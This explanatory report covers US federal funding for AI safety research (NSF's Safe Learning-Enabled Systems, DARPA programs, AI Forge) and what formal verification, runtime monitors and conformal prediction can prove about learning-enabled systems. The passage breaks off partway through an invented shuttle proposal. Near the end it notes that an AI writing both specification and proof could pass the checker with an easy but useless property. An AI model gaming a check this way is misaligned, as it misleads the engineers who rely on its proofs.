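# US federal funding for AI safety research: safe learning-enabled systems and formal methods

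## What do these programs fund, and how does the money reach a laboratory?

Several US government agencies fund universities, nonprofit laboratories and companies to research how to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, supports basic research across science and engineering. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the Department of Defense, funds high-risk technical research with possible military uses. NSF invests over $700 million a year in AI, according to its *Super Intelligence* page. (NSF is adopting "super intelligence" as its term for AI under an executive order of September 29, 2026.) Its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program (SLES), which funded only safety research, planned to spend $10 million a year.

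### Learning-enabled and safety-critical systems

*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF's solicitation for the program of that name, defines a learning-enabled system as one with embedded machine learning components. A solicitation is the document in which an agency invites proposals and sets the rules for them. Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage.

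A car that brakes based on the output of a camera network is both learning-enabled and safety-critical. A neural network, a large mathematical function whose settings come from training on labelled pictures, turns the camera's picture into a score for "pedestrian ahead". Ordinary code applies the brakes if the score passes a threshold. Only the network is trained, but the braking depends on it, so the whole car counts as learning-enabled. A spam filter is only learning-enabled, and an old mechanical elevator brake is only safety-critical.

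NSF considers more than physical injury to be high stakes, and its examples include criminal justice and finance as well as medicine and autonomous vehicles. It counts silent failures as unsafe behavior, along with crashes and wrong predictions. A system can fail silently, for instance, by reporting high confidence about an input unlike anything in its training data, or by competently pursuing an objective that nobody intended.

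### Why accuracy on a test set is not enough

Engineers usually grade a network on a test set, a fixed collection of labelled pictures that they kept out of training. Suppose, using invented figures, that the set holds 10,000 pictures and that a dangerous condition, a pedestrian in dense fog, appears in one road picture out of 50,000. The chance that the set contains no such picture is (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000, or about 82%. Even in a much larger set, a network that missed every pedestrian in fog would lose only 0.002 percentage points of accuracy. But a fleet of cars that processed a million pictures a day would meet the condition about 20 times a day.

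If a network makes no errors on *n* independent pictures, an engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For 10,000 pictures, that limit is 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 300 errors a day in the same fleet. A single miss may do no harm, because a car takes many pictures a second. But misses caused by fog come in runs, so a calculation that treats them as independent will make the car look safer than it is.

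Engineers can deliberately add rare cases to the test set, but only those they have thought of, and the accuracy figure then no longer estimates how often the car errs on real roads. NSF similarly wrote in the SLES solicitation that a fixed test set gives "only limited assurance" under unprecedented conditions. It doubted that anyone could verify a learned component for every possible input, and suggested that safety guarantees would often have to rest on data generated systematically from realistic but suitably pessimistic environments.

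Michael Littman, who directed the NSF division for information and intelligent systems, told Federal News Network that the program's goal was software that is safe at release and stays safe as it adapts to new data. Tests done before release cannot show that it will stay safe.

### Safety and its neighbors

Funding programs use the words safety, security, fairness, transparency and accountability for different work, and the choice of word can decide who may apply.

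Safety research, as NSF used the term in SLES, deals with unintended harm. Security research assumes an adversary, such as someone who puts stickers on a stop sign so that a vision system misreads it. NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries from SLES, so a defense against such stickers was ineligible even if it might also have prevented accidents. By contrast, adversarial robustness is one of three research areas DARPA lists for AI Forge, which it launched with NSF in 2026. The other two are interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs) and AI control (keeping a system within the limits its operators set).

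Fairness concerns how a system's errors fall on different groups of people. Littman gave the example of facial recognition, where training on 120 faces with an even spread of skin tones gives much better results than training on 10,000 white faces. In the braking car, fairness and safety overlap, because a network that misses pedestrians with dark skin more often is both unfair to them and unsafe for them, even if its average accuracy looks excellent.

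Transparency means that people can see how a system arrived at an output, which Littman said even experts struggle to do for neural networks. In SLES, looking inside a model was a means to safety because it could reveal unexpected behavior that testing from the outside would miss. In AI Forge, interpretability is a research area in its own right. Accountability concerns people and institutions, including who must answer for a crash and whether the records let an investigator establish what happened. Nobody may be answerable for a crash even if every calculation the car made can be inspected, so research on accountability often needs lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers.

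### From Congress to the laboratory

The money starts with an appropriation, a law in which Congress permits an agency to spend a stated sum for a stated purpose. In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), defense research and development came to $143.7 billion, and Congress put 98% of it in a single title of the appropriations law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). DARPA's share is in a "Defense-wide" account that it shares with the Missile Defense Agency and others. The accounts contain program elements, which are budget lines that pay for particular activities, according to an earlier edition of the primer. Two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, also contributed to SLES.

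The agency then writes a solicitation, which defines what counts as relevant work. Revising it can open a program to new applicants. NSF's Formal Methods in the Field program, which funds mathematical techniques for specifying and checking what a system does, at first accepted work in only five areas of computing, including machine learning. NSF's *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)* (2022) opened the program to any other area of computing that stood to benefit directly.

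DARPA usually solicits proposals through a broad agency announcement, which it uses for research that advances the state of the art and not for buying specific equipment. In a guide for its staff, DARPA (2023) requires at least 45 days between the announcement and the proposal deadline. The agency may also hold a Proposers Day, where the official in charge explains the problem and researchers look for partners, and it may invite short abstracts before full proposals.

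The principal investigator, who leads the project, writes a proposal that describes the work and sets out a budget. The university submits the proposal and holds any money awarded.

At NSF, a program officer (a scientist, engineer or educator on the staff) sends the proposal out for merit review. Under the procedure that applied to SLES, three to ten outside experts usually read each proposal and judged its intellectual merit (its potential to advance knowledge) and its broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). The program officer weighs the reviewers' advice and makes a recommendation to a division director. NSF also considers factors that a reviewer of a single proposal would not see, such as whether the projects it funds take different approaches to a question. It tries to answer applicants within six months.

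NSF loosened this procedure in December 2025. In a staff memorandum, NSF (2025) lowered the minimum number of reviews from three to two and let an NSF employee write one of them when staff cannot find enough outside reviewers. It also announced that program officers could recommend an award without a panel discussion if the individual reviews supported it. NSF attributed the changes to a smaller workforce and the backlog from a 43-day government shutdown. It still describes external review as a hallmark of its process and reserves internal reviews for rare cases, but staff judgment can now count for more than it did when NSF chose the SLES projects. According to NSF, the National Science Board, which approves the agency's review criteria, has also recommended using more reviewers from industry and venture capital and placing more emphasis on economic competitiveness and national security.

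Even after a favorable recommendation, only a grants and agreements officer can commit NSF's funds, and a university that hires staff before that officer signs does so at its own risk. NSF prefers standard grants, which commit the full sum at the outset, to continuing grants, which pay in installments and commit money from future budgets.

The principal investigator must send NSF a report each year, at least 90 days before the current budget period ends. A final report and a short public summary of the outcomes are due within 120 days after the grant ends. If a report is missing, NSF holds up further payments and the team's pending proposals. NSF posts the public summary exactly as submitted, so it is the team's own description of its results, not an independent evaluation.

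### Who controls the work

A 1978 law, now the U.S. Code chapter *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), ties the form of an award to its purpose. An agency that mainly wants to acquire goods or services for the government's own use must sign a procurement contract. If it mainly wants to support work that serves a public purpose, it uses a cooperative agreement when it expects "substantial involvement" in the work and a grant when it does not. An agency may also use a contract whenever it decides that one is appropriate.

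Whether the money comes as a grant or a contract affects what a laboratory must do if its research fails. Suppose a team tries to prove that the car will always brake in time, but its method is too slow for a network of realistic size. Under a grant, the team can usually report the failure and try another route to the same goal, whereas under a contract the agency is a customer and the team must deliver whatever the contract specifies. Contracts also involve more paperwork. DARPA's contracts include the standard clauses of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for purchasing, and federal cost accounting standards, according to the agency's *Contracts Management* page.

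An other transaction is a legally binding agreement that is not a procurement contract, grant or cooperative agreement. The Department of Defense uses it for research and prototypes, partly to attract companies that would not accept the usual purchasing rules. The two sides negotiate how much control each has, including who owns the inventions and which milestones trigger payment. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone* guide, the government is expected, where practicable, to contribute no more to a research agreement than the other parties do. Prototype agreements can lead directly to a production order, but research agreements cannot.

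This flexibility also means that other transactions are exempt from many of the rules that promote competition, fair pricing and openness, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) notes. The Defense Department's use of them grew from 496 actions in fiscal year 2017 to 4,391 in fiscal year 2022, and roughly half the money went to consortia, groups of organizations that work in one field of technology. The department's inspector general found that contracting staff had at times broken the rules when making awards through consortia. Some critics also say that officials use these agreements with large, established defense contractors to avoid the burdens of ordinary procurement, which was not the agreements' intended purpose.

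NSF and DARPA differ most in where a project's idea comes from. At NSF, investigators propose their own projects within a broad subject, and outside experts review them. At DARPA, a program manager comes up with the program, sets its goal and milestones, and funds work toward them. Managers typically serve less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers* page. The manager reads every proposal to the program, barring a conflict of interest, and recommends which to fund. The director of the technical office usually checks these choices. The other formal reviewers must be government personnel, though outside specialists may comment on the parts they know about. NSF did pick the subject of SLES, however, and DARPA forbids its managers to replace an applicant's ideas with their own. An NSF investigator still mostly has to persuade other scientists once, before the money arrives, while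 a DARPA team works with the program manager throughout the project.

AI Forge will use a third arrangement. A nonprofit will administer a forum of industry, university and government participants, and the forum will identify, fund and manage university-led research.

### The main programs

The SLES figures below come from the solicitation and from NSF's announcement of the first awards.

| Program | Agency | Years | Purpose | Form of award | Amount |
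|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) | NSF, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | FY2023–FY2024 | Design learning-enabled systems with rigorous evidence of safety | Standard grant | $20 million planned; $10.9 million in the first round |
| Formal Methods in the Field | NSF | Solicitations in 2020, 2022 and 2024, among others | Bring formal methods into practical areas of computing | Grant | — |
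| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | From 2017 | Assure the safety of learning-enabled vehicles and machines, including while they operate | Varies by award | — |
| Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception | DARPA | From 2019 | Defend machine learning against inputs designed to fool it | Varies by award | — |
| Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning | DARPA | From 2022 | Combine neural networks with logical reasoning to make assurance easier | Varies by award | — |
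| AI Forge | DARPA and NSF, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | From 2026 | Advance interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness | University-led projects, funded through the forum | — |

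## What can formal verification prove about a system with a learned component?

Testing shows how a network behaves on the inputs engineers have tried. Formal verification proves that a model of a system meets a specification for every input and environment allowed by stated assumptions. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. By late 2026, researchers could prove narrow specifications for networks with up to 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and broader ones for small networks that steer simple machines. They could not prove that a self-driving car is safe, mainly because nobody can fully specify what "safe" means on a road or describe every road the car will encounter.

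### The verification problem

Let f be the network, X the set of inputs that matter and Y the set of safe outputs. The problem is to prove that, for every input x in X, the output f(x) lies in Y. A single counterexample, an x in X whose output falls outside Y, disproves the property.

For the braking car, X might contain every picture that differs from one photograph of a pedestrian by at most a slight change in each pixel. Y might contain every score high enough to trigger the brakes. Even this small X contains far too many pictures to test one at a time.

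A verifier is a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample. It is sound if its answers are always correct, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time and memory. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns no answer. An unsound verifier is worse because it can certify a dangerous network as safe.

A network with one input and two internal units is enough to show how verifiers work. Each unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero:

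h1 = ReLU(x − 0.5)

h2 = ReLU(0.5 − x)

y = h1 + h2

The input x can be anything from 0 to 1, and the property to prove is y ≤ 0.6.

The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Since x − 0.5 runs from −0.5 to 0.5, h1 runs from 0 to 0.5, and so does h2. Adding the two maximums gives y ≤ 1. That bound is above 0.6, so it neither proves that y stays within the 0.6 limit nor shows a violation. The bound is loose because the calculation allows h1 and h2 to both be 0.5 at once, when h1 reaches 0.5 only if x is 1 and h2 only if x is 0.

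Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack. If x is at least 0.5, h2 is zero and y = x − 0.5, which is at most 0.5. If x is at most 0.5, h1 is zero and y = 0.5 − x, which is also at most 0.5. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 0.5 and the property holds.

### Why large networks are hard

Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Once a verifier fixes the state of every unit, the network reduces to linear arithmetic and the property is easy to check. Verification is hard because there can be so many combinations of states. Two units have four combinations, although only two matter in the example because x cannot be both above and below 0.5. A network with n units can have up to 2^n combinations, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units, and the verifier must check every one it cannot rule out.

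No method is likely to avoid this growth in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear limits on its inputs and outputs. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, here by running the network on the proposed input. But nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

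Their proof turns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle already known to be NP-complete, into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of 0 or 1 for each variable can satisfy a whole list of clauses. Each clause has three terms, and at least one must equal 1. A single ReLU can test a clause with terms q1, q2 and q3:

clause value = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

The value is 1 if any term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. If the network adds up the values of m clauses, the total reaches m only when every clause holds. So a verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach m would also solve 3-SAT quickly. (Network inputs can take values between 0 and 1, so the full proof adds units that force each input to be close to one or the other.)

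This result concerns the worst case, and real networks are often easier. Katz and colleagues built a verifier, also named Reluplex, on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear problems. During its search, the verifier temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output values to be inconsistent, then repairs them. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after repairing it several times. They often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to resolve the rest.

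### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Newer verifiers compute tighter bounds before they split anything. They bound each unit's possible values with a straight line above and a straight line below, both written in terms of the network's input, instead of with a lowest and highest number. In the example, the number entering each ReLU lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Over that range, ReLU(z) never rises above the line 0.5z + 0.25. Substituting x − 0.5 for z gives h1 ≤ 0.5x, and substituting 0.5 − x gives h2 ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x. When the verifier adds these, the x terms cancel and leave y ≤ 0.5. This proves the property without any splitting because the lines preserve both units' dependence on the same x.

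The lines are approximations. At x = 0.5 the true output is 0, but the lines allow anything up to 0.5. In a deep network, this error builds up across layers until the final bound is too loose to prove anything. The verifier then splits the problem into two branches, either by dividing the input range or by fixing one ReLU as on in one branch and off in the other, and computes tighter bounds for each. It drops each branch where the bounds prove the property and keeps splitting the rest. Meanwhile, it searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one.

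Splitting accounts for a large share of what verifiers can now prove. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of the field's annual contest, which had some support from NSF and DARPA. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that propagates bounds but never splits, proved 544 properties in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, from a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines bound propagation with splitting and several refinements, and proved 1,982.

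### How large a network can be

Eight teams took part in the 2025 contest, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, eleven teams submitted tools, and the organizers ran them on rented computers of equal cost. Each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The results below are for the winning tool on seven of the 30 sets of tasks.

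| Task set | What the network does | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | Classifies photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifies small pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | Recognizes road signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | Classify small pictures | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
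| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft when to turn | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP | Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stabilizes a small drone | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on its architecture and the set of allowed inputs, as well as its size. The winner proved all 18 properties of the largest network, which has been among the competition's tasks since 2022, but left unsolved more than a third of the tasks for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, multiply and normalize their internal values in ways that straight lines approximate poorly. A smaller set of allowed inputs makes verification easier. If each pixel can change only slightly, most ReLUs stay on or stay off for every allowed input, so few need splitting. Some of the properties for the largest network allowed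 only one pixel to change.

The traffic-sign networks are the closest of these to the braking car, and no tool proved any property about them. Their weights are only +1 or −1, to save computing power. The properties required the networks to still classify a sign correctly when each pixel could change by between 1 and 15 steps. For 36 of the 45 tasks, the winning tool found a change that caused a misclassification.

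Researchers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one that correctly labels 83.5% of small test pictures. For 66.0% of the pictures, a verifier could also prove that the label would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network built to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

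A verifier is itself software and can contain bugs. The organizers rejected 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner because they were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organizers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they catch a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, but the set's designers had removed the tasks for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore not expose unsound tools. On other sets, the organizers rejected ten of ACT's answers. The contest includes some tasks with known answers to catch such errors, among them 100 logic puzzles converted into networks using a construction like the one in the NP-completeness proof.

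Rounding can also undermine a proof. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers run networks with rounded ones, so a proof may not hold for the network on the chip when an output lies very close to the limit. Reluplex had the same weakness. Its developers checked and corrected its rounding errors but did not claim that this made it sound.

### Collision avoidance: a proved network in an unsafe system

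ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, was the main test case for Reluplex and is still used in the competition. Its developers first stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft computers. An early prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Each network takes in the distance and angle to another aircraft, that aircraft's heading and the speeds of both. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

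Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They also found an input on which one network gave advice inconsistent with the original table. There had already been signs of this fault in simulations, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining. The first property took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and the program timed out on the other four. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within a limit of 116 seconds each, often in less than three seconds.

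These results concern single pieces of advice, but a collision depends on a sequence of them, because each turn changes the positions that the network receives next. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed this loop by dividing the possible positions and speeds into cells and working backward from collisions to find the cells that could lead to one. Where they could not prove safety, they made the cells smaller, and eventually they found encounters in which the original, unsimplified networks steered the aircraft into a collision. The system was unsafe despite the properties proved about its networks, because those properties did not include avoiding collisions over a whole encounter.

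### From the network to the machine

Working backward from danger is one form of reachability analysis. The forward version starts with every state the machine might begin in, computes a set that contains every state it could be in one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets contains a crash, the machine is safe for the steps computed. The sets have to be somewhat too large, for the same reason as the interval bounds in the worked example. The excess grows with every step, so after enough steps the sets may include crashes that could never happen.

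A barrier certificate can prove that a machine stays safe without computing each step of its motion. It is a function B of the machine's state that is zero or negative at every allowed starting state and positive at every unsafe one. If no movement of the machine can take B from zero or below to above zero, the machine never reaches an unsafe state.

For a car approaching a pedestrian who is standing still, let d be the gap in meters, v the speed in meters per second and a the deceleration under full braking. The car needs v²/(2a) meters to stop, so a suitable function is

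B = v²/(2a) − d

At 20 meters per second, with brakes that slow the car by 8 meters per second every second, the stopping distance is 25 meters. With a gap of 30 meters, B is 25 − 30 = −5. Under full braking, each meter the car travels shortens both the gap and the remaining stopping distance by a meter, so B stays the same. In a crash, the gap would be zero while the car was still moving, which would make B positive. So a car that brakes fully while B is zero or less cannot hit the pedestrian.

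For more complicated machines, researchers train a network to act as the barrier and then verify it. In one set of competition tasks, this method was applied to control problems with two to six state variables, with the barrier, the controller and the machine's physics combined into one network. Three tools settled all 12, proving six certificates and refuting six. But the method requires checking every possible state, so it becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows, and a camera picture has thousands.

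Engineers can also leave the learned controller unproved and use runtime assurance, which means monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler, trusted controller when a limit is near. In a common design, the Simplex architecture, the learned controller operates the machine most of the time. A monitor checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the machine safe, and switches to it before that is no longer possible.

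In the car, the fallback is full braking and the monitor checks B. If it checks ten times a second, a car moving at 20 meters per second covers 2 meters between checks. The monitor must then trigger the brakes while the gap is still at least 27 meters, with extra room for acceleration and for the brakes to respond. The engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the fallback, however large or unusual the learned controller is.

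This works well only if a safe fallback exists and the monitor knows the true state. An airplane in flight can't simply stop as a car can. And if the car measures the gap with a camera network, the proof again depends on a learned component being correct. If the network misses a pedestrian in fog, the monitor computes B as if the road were empty and gets a value that indicates safety.

### Guarantees from data

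Conformal prediction puts a statistical limit on such measurement errors without analyzing the network. Suppose engineers measure how far the network's distance estimates are from the true distances in 99 cases that they did not use for training. These 99 errors are the calibration scores. For 95% coverage, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that is 1.8 meters, the car uses a range of 1.8 meters on either side of each new estimate, and the monitor can subtract 1.8 meters from the estimated gap to be cautious.

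The new case brings the number of scores to 100, and its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest calibration score, so that score is the threshold. In general, for n calibration scores and coverage c, the threshold is the calibration score whose rank is (n + 1) × c, rounded up.

The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. If engineers collect the calibration data in summer and the car then drives through winter, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies. Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all conditions, so the car could be outside the limit on almost every foggy day as long as it is within the limit on almost every clear one. One miss in 20 is far too many for brakes, and higher coverage takes more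 data. A 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 calibration scores.

Two tools in the 2026 competition offer conformal methods alongside exact ones. Ladner and colleagues report that the developers of one, NNV, say the conformal method scales better to larger networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Who writes the specification, and is the environment model true?

No formula defines a pedestrian, so nobody can write "detects every pedestrian" as a property for a verifier. Researchers usually prove local robustness instead, meaning that the network assigns the same label to a given picture and to every picture that differs from it by at most a small amount per pixel. This property is useful but much weaker, because a network that labelled every picture "no pedestrian" would be perfectly robust.

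The changes that verifiers can cover may also be tiny. In one set of 100 competition tasks, a robot's camera moves indoors. The winner settled 99 of the tasks, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimeter, far smaller than the shaking of a car's camera when the car drives over a pothole.

Even experts can write the wrong property. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scoring advice if the other aircraft was distant and much slower. They found violations in 35 networks, but the behavior turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. The verifier's results were correct, but people still had to decide whether the property was the right one to check. For a car, some of those decisions are not technical, such as how often it may brake hard for a plastic bag in order to detect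 more children.

Another problem is that the model of the environment may be wrong. The braking proof used a = 8. On ice, a might be 2, and the stopping distance at the same speed would be 100 meters instead of 25. The proof would still be mathematically valid, but it wouldn't apply to the icy road.

The same gap appears when researchers use a learned model of the world. In one set of tasks, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. A verifier cannot check every possible real image of a taxiway, so the designers added a second network that generates the images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing variations in the surroundings. The winner settled all 60 tasks and proved 59 of the properties, but these proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. The drone tasks also use a learned model, a small network trained to approximate the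 drone's motion, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

Only measurement can show whether such a model is close enough to reality, so a verified system still needs testing. Verification narrows what to test. Engineers can check specific assumptions, such as the grip of the tires, rather than search for any possible failure, and they can monitor those assumptions while the car is in use.

### Does any of this reach large language models?

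Formal verification can so far prove very little about systems that use a language model. The sentence-classification tasks in the competition come from two practical concerns, whether a chatbot recognizes that a user is asking if it is human and whether a medical chatbot recognizes a question that calls for caution. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers. A classifier with 4,000 parameters then labels the list, and the proof applies only to this classifier. The designers used software to generate rewordings of each sentence and drew a box around the resulting numbers. A proof covers every point in the box, but a rewording that the software did not produce may lie outside it. Even within these boxes, the winner found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 cases.

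*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) went further with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. The paper checks whether the model's choice of next token (a word or piece of a word) stays the same when the numbers representing the input change slightly. Its method estimates bounds and widens them by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples at one very small range of change. With a factor of 2, it certified 40%, and neither random sampling nor deliberate attacks found a false certificate in 450 trials on GPT-2 and a smaller model. Because tests justify the safety factor, the result is good evidence but not a strict proof. The range is also so small that replacing one word with another would almost certainly fall outside it.

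Today's large open models have hundreds of billions of parameters, thousands of times as many as GPT-2. Faster verifiers would not be enough to verify them, because the lack of a specification is at least as serious an obstacle as their size. Whether a model's next word stays the same has little to do with whether its answer is true or helps someone commit a crime.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

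Some researchers nevertheless want mathematical guarantees to become the standard for powerful AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. Society already holds critical infrastructure to high safety standards, and they argue that AI systems of comparable importance should meet standards at least as strict. They would require developers to show that systems above certain thresholds of risk or capability are safe.

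The main objection is that the first two parts may be impossible to build for the systems that matter most. Physics describes a braking car well, but no tested model predicts what millions of people will do with a chatbot's answers. No one can yet state "causes no serious harm" in mathematical terms either. A proof based on a poor world model could be worse than none if it led people to relax other precautions. ACAS Xu partly supports the objection. Its physics is simple and experts chose the properties to verify, yet those properties did not rule out collisions.

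Supporters can reply that the proposal asks for high confidence, not certainty. A world model can include ranges and probabilities, so a cautious engineer would prove the car safe for every road grip from ice to dry asphalt and accept that it will drive slowly. A monitor can detect when reality departs from the model and trigger a fallback. The large model could also design a small controller or write a program, and the verifier could check that instead of the large model itself. Bak and Tran's work also supports this side, because formal analysis of the whole loop exposed the collisions.

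These replies are convincing for AI that designs or runs machines with known physics and a clear definition of failure, such as a power grid or a fleet of drones. They are much weaker for a general assistant that gives advice or acts on the internet, where the harm comes through other people's choices. Dalrymple and colleagues say only that the research they describe could "plausibly" produce such guarantees while keeping the systems competitive with others.

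### Have AI-written proofs made verification cheap?

In a machine-checked proof, a small program called a proof checker confirms every step. People have used this method to prove that conventional software, such as the operating system core seL4, meets its specification. The practical argument against it has long been that writing the steps takes experts a great deal of time. AI could do much of this work, and its unreliability would matter less than usual because the checker rejects incorrect proofs and a language model can then try again.

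The 2026 verification competition provides one measure of how much AI has reduced the labor. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built a verifier, vibecheck, in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It came second among 13 tools, ahead of several that research groups had developed over years. It settled 3,108 tasks in the main track, compared with the winner's 3,164, and the organizers recorded no wrong answers from it.

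But vibecheck is an AI-written program that searches for proofs. Confidence in it comes from its competition results, and it could still contain an error that none of the tasks exposed. It would be safer for every verifier to output its proof in a form that a simple, independent program could check. Katz and colleagues suggested this as a possible next step in 2017, and the competition's organizers still describe it as a longer-term goal.

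Researchers have begun to try AI on industrial-scale proofs about conventional software. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) applies language models to theorems about seL4. How many hours AI would save on a proof of that kind remains uncertain, because competition scores don't measure it. By late 2026, there was stronger evidence that AI had greatly reduced the work of building verification tools than that it had made proofs about whole systems easy.

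Making proofs easier to produce would also not make good specifications much easier to write. An AI system that writes both the specification and the proof can succeed by choosing a property that is easy to prove but useless. In the worked example, it could prove y ≤ 1 from the interval bounds alone, and the checker would accept the proof even though the engineer needed y ≤ 0.6. Someone who understands the machine still has to read the specification and decide whether it rules out the failures that matter.

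## What did the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program ask of applicants?

Applicants to the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program (SLES) had to state in plain English what "safe" meant for their system and explain how they would show that the system met that standard. NSF posted the solicitation, NSF 23-562, on February 27, 2023, with deadlines of May 26, 2023, and January 16, 2024.

### Money and eligibility

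NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024, funding about nine projects a year. It offered two types of grant.

| | Foundation project | Synergy project |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | Up to $800,000 | $800,001 to $1,500,000 |
| Duration | Up to three years | Up to four years |
| Awards at each deadline | Up to five | Up to four |
| Experiment on an actual learning-enabled system | Not specifically required | Required |

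Five Foundation grants and four Synergy grants of the maximum size would use up one year's $10 million budget. Averaged over its full term, the largest Foundation grant provides about $267,000 a year for the whole team, and the largest Synergy grant provides $375,000.

Only US universities and colleges, and US nonprofits such as research laboratories and professional societies, could apply. A company could still join a university's team, for example as an unpaid collaborator. Each researcher could take part in only one proposal per deadline and hold a leading role in no more than two awards over the life of the program. NSF also barred universities from volunteering their own money, so a rich university could not gain an advantage by adding to the budget.

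NSF wanted SLES to create a community in which people who build learning-enabled systems work with people who reason rigorously about safety. It told teams to budget for a yearly meeting of principal investigators and encouraged students to attend.

### An invented proposal, section by section

Applicants had 15 pages to describe a project, including four required sections headed Components, Rationale, Safety Plan and Validation. If any section was missing, NSF returned the proposal without review.

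Suppose a team applies for a Synergy grant to make a campus shuttle stop for pedestrians in poor visibility. All the figures here are invented. The shuttle travels at up to 8 meters per second (about 18 miles per hour).

Under Components, applicants described the system's parts and explained why those parts suited it. The shuttle has a camera network that estimates the distance to the nearest pedestrian, and a monitor that decides when to brake. The team argues that the distance estimate needs machine learning because nobody can write rules that recognize people in every posture and kind of clothing. The monitor needs only a formula, so the team writes it as ordinary code.

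In the Rationale, applicants had to state the safety claim in plain language and explain why it was critical. NSF wanted the claim to be "end-to-end", covering the whole system. An accuracy figure for the camera network would not be enough, just as the properties proved about the ACAS Xu networks did not rule out collisions. In its first draft, the team claims that the shuttle will stop in time for a person standing in its path in at least 999 encounters out of 1,000.

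Because the claim is precise, the team can calculate that it allows a collision every five days if the shuttle meets 200 people a day. The team therefore adds a radar and has the monitor use the shorter of the two distance estimates. If each sensor fails in one encounter out of 1,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail in one encounter out of a million, or about once in 14 years at 200 encounters a day.

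The Safety Plan had two jobs. It had to list the environmental assumptions behind the claim, and it had to describe a technique, at least partly automated or interactive, for establishing how far the claim holds. The team assumes that:

- the road is free of ice, so the brakes can slow the shuttle by at least 4 meters per second every second
- the person stands still, in full view, from 20 meters away
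- the two sensors fail independently
- future encounters resemble the ones in the team's tests

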